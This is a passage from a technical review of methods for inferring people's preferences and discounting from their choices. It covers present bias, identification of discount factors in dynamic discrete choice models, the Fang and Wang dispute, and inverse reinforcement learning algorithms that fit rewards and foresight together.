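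About half of the participants didn't take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, which is evidence against the idea that nearly everyone does. But the experiment doesn't show that most people infer a preference for the café, and it can't distinguish people who reasoned about temptation from people who found the walks confusing and picked an answer at random.

The paper also compares the 54% with the model's 0.59, but the 54% is the share of people who chose the café, while the 0.59 is how confident a single observer should be in that answer. If all 50 people had been 59% confident in the café and each had named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have chosen the café.

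The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a report on a grant that supported the work, describes the preferences that people and the model inferred as similar overall. That description is fair for the first experiment but overstates the similarity in the third.

### What the inference depends on

Trying every combination of values works only in tiny worlds. Three restaurants with two utilities each, and ten possible values per utility, give a million sets of preferences. Ten possible beliefs, five values each of k and alpha, and three types of agent bring the total to 750 million candidates, and the learner has to simulate the plans of each one. A realistic application would need approximations, and the paper doesn't test any.

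Whether the learner infers that Alice likes the café also depends on its prior about how much people dislike walking, because that affects how easily noise could explain her path. A doughnut lover who goes to the north shop instead of the south one walks only one extra step. If each step reduces utility by 0.1 and alpha is 10, such a person will choose the wrong shop about 27% of the time, and Alice's path is unremarkable. If each step reduces utility by 0.5, this will happen less than 1% of the time, and temptation becomes a much better explanation.

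More data would reduce the influence of some priors, but not of the choice of biases to include. Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they plan, even if the learner favours simple explanations. The model gets an answer by considering only a few ways of planning badly. If the person's real problem is something else, such as forgetting where the restaurants are, the learner will attribute the behaviour to whichever of the explanations it considers fits best.

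Comparing a model's inferences with human judgements doesn't test whether the inferences are correct, because the people in the experiments were judging drawings and there was no true preference to discover. Agreement shows that the model has captured how people usually explain each other's behaviour, but those explanations may be wrong, particularly for biases that people don't recognise in themselves. Evans and colleagues name better standards and more realistic settings as the two priorities for further work.

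### Procrastinators, hikers and chocolate

The tutorial by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan applies the same approach to a worker who puts a task off until the last possible day. Suppose working has a utility of −1, finishing brings a reward of 4 a day later, each day of delay reduces that reward by 0.1, and k = 2. On the first day, working now is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, and working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45. A naive worker therefore waits, and keeps waiting each day for the same reason. After eight days of delay, the worker reaches the last possible day. Working is then worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, which is slightly better than doing nothing, so the worker does the task.

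The tutorial compares two learners that watch such a worker. With two days left, the learner that assumes consistency is almost sure that the worker doesn't care about the task, and gives a probability of only 0.005 to last-minute work. The learner that allows for naive discounting gives it about 0.2. (It doesn't go higher because the worker might still be consistent and uninterested, or might discount too steeply to do the work even on the last day.)

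When the worker does finish the task, the first learner reverses its conclusion and infers that the task matters a lot and that the worker's choices are extremely noisy. The second learner also raises its estimate of the reward, but hardly changes its estimate of the noise. The second learner's account is much more useful for deciding whether to offer this worker an earlier deadline.

In *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), Evans and colleagues examine a person who promises to comment on a friend's paper and then puts it off for the remaining seven days. Leaving the promise open makes the person slightly worse off each day. A consistent person would accept that only if they meant to do the work, so a learner that assumes consistency infers a lot of noise in the person's choices. This learner and one that allows for naive discounting both conclude that helping the friend is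 worth little to the person, but the second infers a higher value.

The same paper covers people who plan badly for other reasons. Suppose a hiker can climb a short, safe peak or a tall one with a better view and a small risk of disaster. If the hiker calculates the risk exactly, choosing the tall peak shows that the view is worth the risk to them. But if the risk is 1% and the hiker only imagines ten ways the climb could go, there is about a 90% chance that none of them ends in disaster. A learner can then infer much less from the choice about how the hiker weighs the view against the danger.

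Short-sightedness can lead a learner to overestimate how much a person values a familiar option. In another example from the tutorial, a person repeatedly chooses between chocolate and an unknown box. The box contains either champagne every time, worth 20, or nothing every time, and the person gives champagne a 30% chance. Someone with T choices left who values chocolate at c can expect 0.3 × 20T + 0.7 × c(T − 1) from trying the box once and then sticking with whichever is better. Never trying it makes sense only if c is above 6T/(0.3T + 0.7).

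If there are ten choices and the person never opens the box, a learner that assumes full foresight will infer that chocolate is worth at least 16.2. If the person looks only one choice ahead, it may be worth as little as 6. A learner that allows for short-sightedness considers both possibilities, so its estimate is lower and less certain.

*More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) extends the approach to memory by modelling people who forget what they have seen while finding their way around. In simulations, the method recovered the strength of an agent's memory from fewer than 100 steps. The paper also uses the model to design assistants that allow for forgetfulness. However, the simulated agents forgot in exactly the way the method assumed, so these results don't show how well it would work on people.

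### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person may also not know their own tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. The person sees how rewarding each choice was, but an observer sees only the choices.

Their first model limits the person's regret, which is the reward they would have earned by always choosing the best option minus the reward they earned. Total regret can keep growing, but the average regret per choice must shrink to zero. The model doesn't specify how the person learns.

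With this assumption, the observer can find the best option by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person chose last and 0 to everything else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most the person's regret plus 1. For example, if the regret is 100 after 10,000 choices, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice. A similar result holds for problems with several states, where the observer remembers the last action in each state.

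This is closer to imitation than to learning preferences, because the observer learns nothing about the other options. If thrillers became unavailable, it would have no basis for suggesting something else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. Suppose a person watches a thriller every night. They might think all other genres are worthless, or like all genres equally. Both are consistent with zero regret, so any guess must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one case, and more observations won't help.

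The impossibility in this proof arises because the person always takes the best option, so their choices give no information about how much worse the others are. It has little to do with learning, since the person never changes their behaviour.

In the second model, the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the truth. The observer can then infer the difference in rewards from how often the person chooses each option. If the person has chosen A n times and B m times, the observer estimates that A's reward is ln(n/m)/alpha higher than B's.

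Suppose the true difference is 1 and alpha is 1, so that an experienced person chooses A 73% of the time. If the person chooses at random for the first 20 rounds and is fully experienced after that, the observer's estimate of the difference will be about 0.78 after 100 rounds and 0.98 after 1,000. The effect of the early mistakes fades as long as the person's errors shrink fast enough.

The results for the two models are almost opposites:

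| What the observer tries to recover | Person whose average regret vanishes | Person who becomes Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often an experienced person would choose each option | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The sizes of the rewards | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The guarantee below the conjectures in the last column depends on how often the person makes the least likely choice. This can be a serious limitation, because the observer needs some mistakes to learn from and a very reliable person makes too few. With a reward difference of 1 and an alpha of 10, for example, an experienced person would choose the worse option about once in 22,000 rounds. The conjectured bounds don't depend on how often this happens.

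The guarantee also requires the observer to know alpha. In problems with several states, the method recovers Q-values rewards rather than rewards, and it assumes that the Q-values in each state add up to a known number. Without that assumption, the choices would reveal only the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state. Knowing only these differences leaves the rewards open to potential shaping, the ambiguity that makes a slightly wrong gamma dangerous. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set gamma to 1 throughout, so their results don't cover an observer who is also unsure how the person discounts.

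## Can a person's discounting be worked out from their choices?

A learner that knew how a person discounts would avoid most of the errors that come from assuming the wrong discount function. In the field of dynamic discrete choice, economists have long tried to estimate discounting and preferences together from people's choices. They found that choices alone, however many are observed, contain no information about the discount factor. Estimating it requires either an extra assumption about the person's utility (economists' word for reward) or a special kind of data.

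### One model with two names

In 1987 John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. A manager who planned optimally from mileage alone would always treat two buses with the same mileage alike, but real managers don't. Rust therefore assumed that each option had an additional random payoff in each period, which Zurcher could see but an outside observer could not. If these hidden payoffs follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(Q/sigma), where Q is the option's value without the hidden payoff and sigma is the scale of the hidden payoffs.

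Rawat and Rust show that machine-learning researchers arrived at the same equations from another direction. Sigma corresponds to 1/alpha in IRL, and the bonus for randomness in the maximal causal entropy model equals the average hidden payoff of the chosen option. Economists interpret the variation in a person's choices as a sensible response to things they can't observe, while IRL researchers treat it as error or as a preference for randomness. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities, so what economists have proved about discount factors also holds in IRL. (The Boltzmann-rational model differs slightly, because it calculates Q as if later choices were free of noise, but it has the same problem.)

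### Why every discount factor fits

Suppose a person who could exercise or rest exercises 62% of the time. The log odds of exercising, which are the natural logarithm of 62/38, are about 0.5. With an alpha of 1, this is how much more exercising is worth to the person than resting. Suppose also that exercising improves the person's prospects from the next step onward by 2. Then

0.5 = immediate utility of exercising, compared with resting + gamma × 2.

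Two explanations fit the person's choices perfectly. If gamma is 0.9, the immediate utility of exercise must be −1.3, so the person dislikes exercise and does it for the later benefits. If gamma is 0, the immediate utility must be 0.5, so the person enjoys exercise and ignores the later benefits.

In a longer problem, the value of the person's prospects also depends on gamma, but their choices still don't reveal it. For any gamma, we can work backwards from the last date to find utilities that reproduce every choice probability exactly. At the last date there is no future left, so the log odds equal the difference in immediate utility, which gives the value of reaching each final state. One date earlier, the log odds equal the difference in immediate utility plus gamma times a difference in prospects. This second term is now known, so subtracting it gives the immediate utility. The same step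 can be repeated back to the first date.

Rust proved in 1994 that the discount factor, gamma, can't be recovered from choices alone, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar extended the result in 2002. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) gives a version for problems that never end. Once the utility of one option is set to 0 in every state, exactly one utility function fits the data for each gamma from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For example, a problem with five states and two actions has five log odds and five unknown utilities, which leaves no data to determine gamma.

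The same construction works for present bias. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) considers sophisticated agents. Working backwards, we weight the difference in prospects by beta × delta instead of gamma, and we discount later rewards by delta when calculating the prospects. For every beta and delta, some utility function fits the choices perfectly, so a present-biased person and a time-consistent person with different tastes can behave identically at every step.

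A reward learner that puts no restrictions on rewards will fit the data equally well at every gamma, so any single value it outputs must come from its other assumptions. Economists usually choose a plausible value in advance, such as 0.95. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) still treats the discount factor as known because inferring it would take further assumptions or data.

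### Circumstances that change only the future

The most common extra assumption is an exclusion restriction, under which two situations differ in the person's future prospects but not in the immediate utility of some action. Any difference in how often the person takes that action must then be due to those prospects.

Abbring and Daljord describe several studies that rely on this idea. Finkelstein and colleagues studied Americans whose insurance made them pay 25% of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, and then all costs until it reached $5,726. Someone who ignores the future will cut back on drugs only after reaching $2,510, while a forward-looking person who is close to that total late in the year will cut back earlier. Rossi studied drivers who collected points towards a reward when they bought petrol, and found that they bought it more often as they got closer to the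 reward.

Suppose such a driver has log odds of 1.2 of buying petrol when close to the reward, and 0.4 when further away. Buying improves the driver's prospects by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second, and the immediate utility u is the same in both. Then

1.2 = u + beta × delta × 2

0.4 = u + beta × delta × 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives beta × delta = 0.8, and u must be −0.4. This is real progress, because without the restriction any discounting would fit. But the equations determine only the product, and people with the same product can value the distant future very differently:

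| Discounting that fits | Weight on the next step | Weight 30 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| beta = 1, delta = 0.8 (consistent) | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| beta = 0.842, delta = 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| beta = 0.8, delta = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

### Why a restriction can leave several answers

In the petrol example, the improvements of 2 and 1 were given. That is reasonable if the next date is the last one. Otherwise, their sizes depend on the discount factor, and the equation for gamma may have several solutions even if the person is known to be consistent.

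Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions. The person takes the first action 50% of the time in one state and 49% in another, a difference of 0.04 in log odds. Gammas of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain this difference, because multiplying each gamma by the relevant difference in prospects gives roughly 0.04. The difference in prospects is about 0.12 when gamma is 0.34 and about 0.04 when it is 0.95. A gamma of 0.34 means a planning horizon of 1.5 steps, while 0.95 means one of 20.

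An exclusion restriction provably leaves only isolated possible values of the discount factor gamma, and only finitely many if values very close to 1 are ruled out. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov later tightened this result, showing that there are at most as many possible values as states.

Some problems do have a single answer. When Zurcher replaced an engine, its mileage went back to zero, so nothing about the old engine affected what came next. This makes the equation for gamma linear, and a linear equation has at most one solution unless gamma drops out of it. The same is true of a firm that can leave a market for good. But if a firm could enter and leave a market for free, it would only need to consider the current period's profit, so its discounting couldn't be worked out from its choices.

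A second restriction can also help. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows a gamma of 0.07 or 0.90 and the other allows 0.17 or 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But when they added sampling noise too small to show in the choice probabilities at two decimal places, the data fitted any value from 0.10 to 0.28 or from 0.79 to 0.91. So even when two restrictions identify gamma in theory, it may be impossible in practice to tell a very impatient person from a fairly patient one.

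These results also depend on assumptions that choices can't confirm. One is about the distribution of the hidden payoffs. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that if we assume almost nothing about this distribution, every gamma fits again. Another is that the utility of one option is the same in every state, or differs between states by known amounts. The exclusion restriction may also be false. Sometimes no gamma then satisfies it, which reveals the mistake, but often a wrong gamma fits.

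Magnac and Thesmar had shown that a different restriction always gives a single gamma, provided that prospects vary enough. Their restriction requires two situations to have the same "current value", which combines immediate utility with part of the future. In the example with 0.34 and 0.95, it gives 0.31. But real situations that satisfy it are hard to find, and Abbring and Daljord point out that applied papers often cite the result as if it were about immediate utility.

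Discount factors estimated from people's choices can look odd. In a study of margarine purchases, Daljord, Dubé and Kong assumed that rival brands' prices don't affect the immediate utility of buying a given brand. Those prices help predict future prices, which matter to a shopper who knows that buying a brand creates a habit. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov report that the estimated discount factor was 0.41 per week, at which a reward four weeks away keeps less than 3% of its value. Few people are so impatient in general. The estimate may reflect how far ahead people think when they buy margarine, which would make it a poor guide to how they value their future.

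### Separating present bias from long-run discounting

Telling beta and delta apart takes at least three dates. At the first date, the next reward has weight beta × delta and the one after it has weight beta × delta². If beta × delta is known to be 0.8, the second weight is 0.8 × delta, which is 0.80 if delta is 1 and 0.76 if delta is 0.95. If an action raises the last reward by 1, the log odds of choosing it differ by 0.04 between the two values of delta. That is about one percentage point when the person chooses each action about half the time.

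Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov show that two exclusion restrictions usually narrow beta and delta down to a finite number of possible pairs. They then simulated a three-date problem with a beta of 0.80 and a delta of 0.50. They recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. But in 100 repetitions with probabilities estimated from a million simulated people each, the estimates spread out along the curve beta × delta = 0.40, so the product was fairly precise but beta and delta were not. A model that assumed people were time-consistent gave a precise discount factor of 0.40. That is the right weight for a reward one step away, but it makes the weights on later rewards too low. A reward five steps away gets a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.025.

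Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion for sophisticated people. In Tsubota's model, there is a final date, immediate utilities stay the same over time, and some pairs of actions and states have equal utility. Changes in behaviour as the final date approaches can then determine beta, delta and the utilities uniquely. Tsubota reports that the estimates performed well in simulations.

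Later simulations with an adapted version of this method suggest that estimating the extra parameter can make estimates of delta less accurate overall. Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, simulated a million people at a time with a beta of 0.70 and a delta of 0.80. A model that ignored present bias estimated delta with an average bias of 0.049. Estimating both parameters reduced that bias to 0.034, but the estimates varied more from sample to sample, so the typical error rose from 0.083 to 0.109. Someone who only needs a rough value for delta may do better with the wrong model, though it can't detect present bias.

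A naive person's discounting is even harder to work out, because their choice today depends on what they expect to do later, and an observer sees only what they actually do. The methods for sophisticated people use observed later choices in place of expected ones, which doesn't work when the two differ. Tsubota assumes that people predict their own bias correctly, because the size of any misjudgment can't be worked out from the data. Mahajan and colleagues found a way to estimate partial naivety in a study of insecticide-treated bed nets, but it relies on a three-date problem and a particular set of exclusion restrictions.

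### The mammography dispute

Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed a much more general result in 2015, in a study of women's decisions about mammograms. Their model had three discounting parameters: beta, delta and the present bias that a person expects to have in the future. The third equals beta for a sophisticated person and 1 for a completely naive one. They claimed that with enough exclusion restrictions, almost any data generated by the model would determine all three parameters and the utilities. Many later papers cited the study for this analysis.

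*A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) shows that Fang and Wang's proof fails. Fang and Wang noted that four or more restrictions give more equations than unknowns. A theorem from topology then implies, under certain conditions, that the equations have no solution for almost all conceivable data. Because the model did generate the data, the true parameters must be a solution, and Fang and Wang concluded that there could be no others.

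The mistake is in the words "almost all", which allow exceptions as long as they make up a negligible share of all conceivable data. When there are more equations than unknowns, the data the model can generate are such a negligible share, and all of them are exceptions. The theorem therefore has no implications for them.

Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with a model that has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and three measurements that each equal a₁ + a₂. The model requires the three measurements to be equal, so almost any three numbers are inconsistent with it. If the true values are 2 and 3, all three measurements are 5, but 1 and 4 fit equally well. Fang and Wang's reasoning would imply that 2 and 3 are the only solution. Much the same problem can arise with beta and delta, except that they are multiplied rather than added.

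Tsubota describes Fang and Wang's identification results as refuted. That is true of their proof, but the parameters may still be recoverable. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov think their own results support Chan's 2017 study of welfare benefits, which built on the same idea, and possibly Fang and Wang's model too. But their theorems cover only sophisticated people, so the claim about naivety still lacks a general proof. The estimates for mammograms could be right, but the original argument doesn't establish that the data determined them.

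### Choices that change over time

Liu and Lin's recent method for consistent decision-makers assumes that immediate utilities and the workings of the environment stay the same from one date to the next, instead of requiring two situations with equal utility. If a person's behaviour in the same state still changes, their prospects must have changed, for example because a contract is about to end.

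In their example, a firm can repair a machine or keep running it. An unrepaired machine is worn at the next date with a probability of 25% if it is in good condition now and 75% if it is already worn. A repair lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. The observer knows this and sees how often firms repair at three dates:

| Date | Machine in good condition | Worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.15% | 57.67% |
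| 2 | 27.19% | 60.23% |
| 3 | 33.63% | 67.26% |

For machines in good condition, the log odds of repair are 0.106 lower at date 1 than at date 2. The cost of a repair hasn't changed, so this difference must equal gamma times a change in prospects. The choices at dates 2 and 3 show that the change in prospects is −0.132, and dividing −0.106 by −0.132 gives a gamma of 0.80. The calculation needs three dates, because any gamma would fit the choices from only two, but it needs no assumption about what happens after date 3.

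The method fails if behaviour doesn't change over time, and it is imprecise if behaviour changes in uninformative ways. In one of Liu and Lin's harder simulations, with 10,000 decision-makers, the typical 95% confidence set covered the whole range of discount factors considered. With a million, it was still 0.74 wide. These simulations had only four states and the observer knew exactly how actions affected the state, so a learner in a realistic setting could easily need more data than it will ever have.

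### What data would work better

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov think exclusion restrictions capture present bias poorly, and recommend looking for its defining feature, preference reversals. Experimenters can look for these directly by offering the same rewards at different delays, as in the studies with snacks and juice.

A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a person can do a chore that is unpleasant now and brings a benefit later, without any further action on their part. The chore has an immediate utility of −2, the benefit is worth 4, beta is 0.8, delta is 0.9 and alpha is 1. An observer who knows none of these values except alpha watches the person choose at four different delays:

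| Steps until the benefit | Log odds of doing the chore | Share of the time the person does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 71% |
| 11 | −1.00 | 27% |
| 21 | −1.65 | 16% |

The log odds fall by 1.88 between delays of 1 and 11 steps, and by 0.65 between 11 and 21. Beta scales both falls by the same factor, so their ratio of 0.35 must be delta¹⁰, which makes delta 0.9. A consistent person who matched the last three rows would do an immediately rewarded chore 77% of the time, but this person does it 88% of the time, which implies a beta of 0.8. With 1,000 choices at each delay, the standard errors would be about 0.02 for delta and 0.03 for beta, far smaller than in the simulation with a million people. Naivety doesn't matter either, because the person has no later choices to predict.

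This works only if the benefit is worth the same whenever it arrives. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov note that someone whose utilities change with the date could show a reversal without present bias, for example because they are unusually hungry today. A learner that watches everyday behaviour will also rarely see the same choice repeated at such different delays unless someone arranges it.

Paying for commitment is another promising source of evidence. Suppose the effort of exercising has a value of −16 on the day and the benefit has a value of 30 one step later, with a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1. On the day, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person stays at home. One step earlier, it is worth 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 7, so a sophisticated person would pay up to 7 for a contract that forced them to go. With a beta of 0.4, exercise would be even less attractive on the day, and they would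 pay only up to 5.6. An observer who knew the values of the effort and the benefit could therefore infer the size of the bias from the most the person would pay.

A refusal to pay for commitment is much less informative. The person could be time-consistent, naive, or sophisticated but worried that something more important might come up on the day. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov knew of no study that had formally used demand for commitment to identify discounting in these models.

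Observing the same person in a second environment, which was enough to tell Ann and Ben apart in the detour example, can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that it can determine the whole reward function up to a constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also proved a similar result for the same rewards under two different discount factors. But both results assume the discount factors are known, so they show how to find the rewards, not the discounting. A second environment adds equations, and with three or more actions there would usually be more equations than unknowns even with gamma unknown. But the mammography dispute is a reason not to treat that count as proof that only one gamma fits.

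## How well do algorithms work that fit the reward and the person's foresight together?

Choices alone don't reveal how a person discounts, because many explanations fit any behaviour equally well. Researchers have still built algorithms that infer foresight from behaviour, in most cases along with the rewards. Each algorithm depends on an added assumption, for example that several people want the same things.

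### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a very general version of this problem in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which can be any behavioural model. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is the person's policy.

Whatever the policy is, at least three odd pairs fit it perfectly:

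- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
- The planner ignores the reward function and simply produces the person's policy, so the rewards could be anything.

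The naive gym-goer who buys a membership and goes home might be getting exactly what they want, always doing what they like least, or acting without regard to any goal. These three explanations make the same predictions in every situation, so more observations can't show which is correct.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each odd pair needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of the person's goals and biases would probably be longer. Preferring simplicity also doesn't help the learner distinguish a realistic pair from a version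 in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner seeks the worst outcome instead of the best.

The proof covers learners that consider every possible planner. A learner can avoid the odd planner-reward pairs by considering only certain planners or rewards, but something other than the behaviour has to justify that restriction.

### Several people with the same goals

Yao and colleagues assume that several demonstrators share one reward function and differ only in gamma. For any gamma, some reward function fits a single demonstrator's behaviour, but the shared reward function has to fit everyone's.

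Suppose the demonstrators choose noisily, as in the maximal causal entropy model, and the observer knows their choice probabilities exactly. For demonstrator i, state s and action a,

log(probability of a)/alpha = average of [r(s') + gammaᵢ × Vᵢ(s')] − Vᵢ(s),

where r(s') is the shared reward for reaching the next state and Vᵢ is the demonstrator's own value function. For any guess at the gammas, these equations are linear in the unknown rewards and values. Each extra demonstrator adds one equation for every combination of state and action, but only one unknown for every state. With enough demonstrators, wrong gammas should therefore lead to contradictions.

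In the simplest test environment, an agent can try to go straight to a final reward of 10, which works 95% of the time. It can also try to collect 6 on the way, which works 90% of the time, or 7, which works 60% of the time. A failed attempt uses up a step. Going straight to the final reward is best when gamma is below 0.43, the stop worth 6 is best between 0.43 and 0.88, and the stop worth 7 is best above 0.88.

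Yao and colleagues tried every pair of different gammas, at intervals of 0.01, for two demonstrators in this environment. For every pair, some reward function reproduced the behaviour perfectly. There are 24 equations and only 12 unknowns, but half of the equations are duplicates because all actions have the same effect in three of the four states. About 40% of the reward functions transferred badly to new environments, where an agent that planned with them lost more than half of the achievable return on average.

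With three demonstrators, only the true gammas allowed any reward function to fit, and this held in all three test environments. This is encouraging, but it depends on exact choice probabilities. An algorithm that works with estimates has to accept approximate matches, which lets more combinations through. The algorithm that Yao and colleagues built for noisy demonstrators got the order of the gammas right every time, but not their values:

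| Environment | True gammas | Inferred gammas | Return lost in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes to a reward | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 21% |
| Small reward nearby, large one far away | 0 or 0.10, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 4% |
| Path along a cliff | 0, 0.20, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0% |

The paper gives both 0 and 0.10 for one of the true values. In the first environment, the middle demonstrator has a planning horizon of 2 steps, but the algorithm infers a horizon of 5.6 steps.

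The algorithm tries a set of gammas and looks for a reward function that would make each simulated demonstrator visit each place as often as the real one does. It uses the results so far to choose which gammas to try next. In the first environment it converged within 50 attempts, whereas a complete search at intervals of 0.01 would take about a million.

Maximum likelihood would be simpler, but the usual version weights step t of the data by gamma^t, where gamma is the discount factor. Changing gamma then changes how much each wrong prediction counts, so a gamma that doesn't reproduce the behaviour can get the highest score.

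A second algorithm is for demonstrators who always take the best action. For each set of gammas, it uses linear programming to find rewards that make everyone's actions better than the alternatives by a clear margin. Yao and colleagues maximised the smallest margin, leaving out choices where no positive margin was possible, and the resulting reward function lost about 1% of the return in new environments. Maximising the sum of the margins over all demonstrators and states led to a 21% loss, and gave two of the three demonstrators the same gamma even though they behaved differently. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the true rewards, but it transferred better here than the one for noisy demonstrators.

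These tests are good evidence about rewards, because the researchers knew the true reward function and checked the inferred one in new environments. But the simulated demonstrators all had the same goals, as the algorithm assumes. Yao and colleagues suggest applying it to intensive care, where they interpret taking patients off ventilators quickly as a sign of a short planning horizon. A doctor who does this may plan as far ahead as a colleague but worry more about the harm that ventilators cause. The algorithm would treat this difference in values as a difference in planning horizon, and might then distort the shared rewards to fit the doctor's behavior.

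### Fitting a discount curve when the rewards are known

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) assume that the observer knows the reward function and has to infer only the discount function, which doesn't have to be exponential.

They interpret the discount function d(t) as the probability that rewards are still available at time t. The hazard rate h(t) is the risk that they disappear at that moment, given that they haven't yet. A constant hazard rate gives exponential discounting. If the person doesn't know the rate and has a certain kind of belief about it (a gamma distribution), the result is

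d(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a, with a hazard rate of a/(b + t).

When a is 1, this is ordinary hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/b. Schultheis and colleagues set a above 1, which avoids the infinite values that ordinary hyperbolic discounting can produce.

Time is continuous in their model. Let V(x, t) be the value of being in state x at time t. The best policy satisfies

h(t) × V(x, t) = the maximum over actions of [reward + change in V as time passes + expected change in V as the state changes],

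where the reward and both changes are rates. The left side is the value that the person expects to lose because rewards may disappear, and the right side is what the best action gains. The last term includes the effect of random movements. With exponential discounting in an unchanging environment, V depends only on the state. Here it also depends on the time, so the best action in the same state can change. To solve the equation, the researchers train a neural network to represent V, adjusting it until the two sides agree at randomly sampled states and times.

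The researchers infer a and b from the moments when a person switches from one action to another. The two actions should be equally good at such a moment, so the method searches for a discount function that brings their values as close together as possible at every observed switch. Each new guess at a and b changes V everywhere, so the researchers differentiate the equation for V with respect to a and b to work out how to improve the guess.

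The researchers tested this method on two simulated tasks. In one, a person decides whether to spend income or invest it at a varying interest rate. In the other, a point on a line can move towards a small reward nearby or a large one further away. They added noise to the switching times and calculated the fit for a grid of values of a and b. The fit was best near the true values, and the suggested improvements mostly pointed towards them. However, the results are shown only as plots, and the typical error isn't reported. They are evidence only about how well the method infers the discount function, because it assumes the rewards are known.

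The method also assumes a resolute agent, one that keeps to its first plan because its discount weights always run from the original starting time. Suppose d(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in days. On day 0, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. On day 30, it values $110 tomorrow at 110 × 31/32 = $106.56 and prefers to wait, because rewards that have lasted 30 days seem less likely to vanish overnight. The agent becomes more patient with time, whereas a present-biased person who had planned to wait would take the $100 when day 30 came. Fitting this model to a present-biased person could therefore give a badly wrong discount function, even if the observer knew the rewards exactly.

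### Learning the planner from data

A discounting formula may leave out a person's other biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data. They trained a neural network that takes a task and a reward function and predicts what the demonstrator will do. The network is differentiable, so the learner can calculate how a small change in the rewards or the network would affect the predictions. It can then adjust both until the predictions match the behaviour. The simulated demonstrators included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters.

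Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a serious problem for this approach, because a flexible network can represent many odd planners. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across many tasks. They also needed either to know the rewards for some tasks or to assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the first case, the network can learn the person's biases from those tasks and then use them to infer the rewards in the others. In the second, it can start from optimal planning and adjust from there.

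Learning the planner could lead to better reward inference than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planning algorithm with a network that only approximates one worsened inference by much more than learning the planner improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine flexible methods with what researchers know about human biases.

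This experiment tested how well the learner inferred rewards, so it is more relevant to preferences than a test of how well it predicted behaviour. The loss from approximate planning is specific to the networks of 2019, and better networks might reduce it a lot. Better networks would still need known rewards or a similar assumption, because even a network that predicted every action perfectly could have learned the wrong pair of planner and rewards.

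### Cutting off the future is different from discounting it

A person may also fail to look beyond a certain point, which is different from caring less about later rewards. Compare an agent that counts the next five rewards fully and ignores the rest with an exponential agent whose gamma is 0.8. The weights add up to 5 in both cases, but they have very different shapes:

| Steps away | Exponential, gamma = 0.8 | Cut-off after five rewards |
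|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0 |

An agent that discounts exponentially will wait for a distant reward if it is large enough, but an agent with a cut-off ignores any reward outside its window, however large. No choice of the discount factor gamma can reproduce this cut-off, because exponential weights never reach zero.

A cut-off also makes an agent time-inconsistent. Suppose it must eventually choose between a reward of 1 four steps away and a reward of 3 six steps away. At first it sees only the 1 and plans to take it. Two steps later, it sees both rewards and switches to the 3. The exponential agent prefers the 3 throughout. Present bias causes the opposite reversal, so a model of short foresight cannot replace a model of temptation.

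### Foresight that varies with the situation

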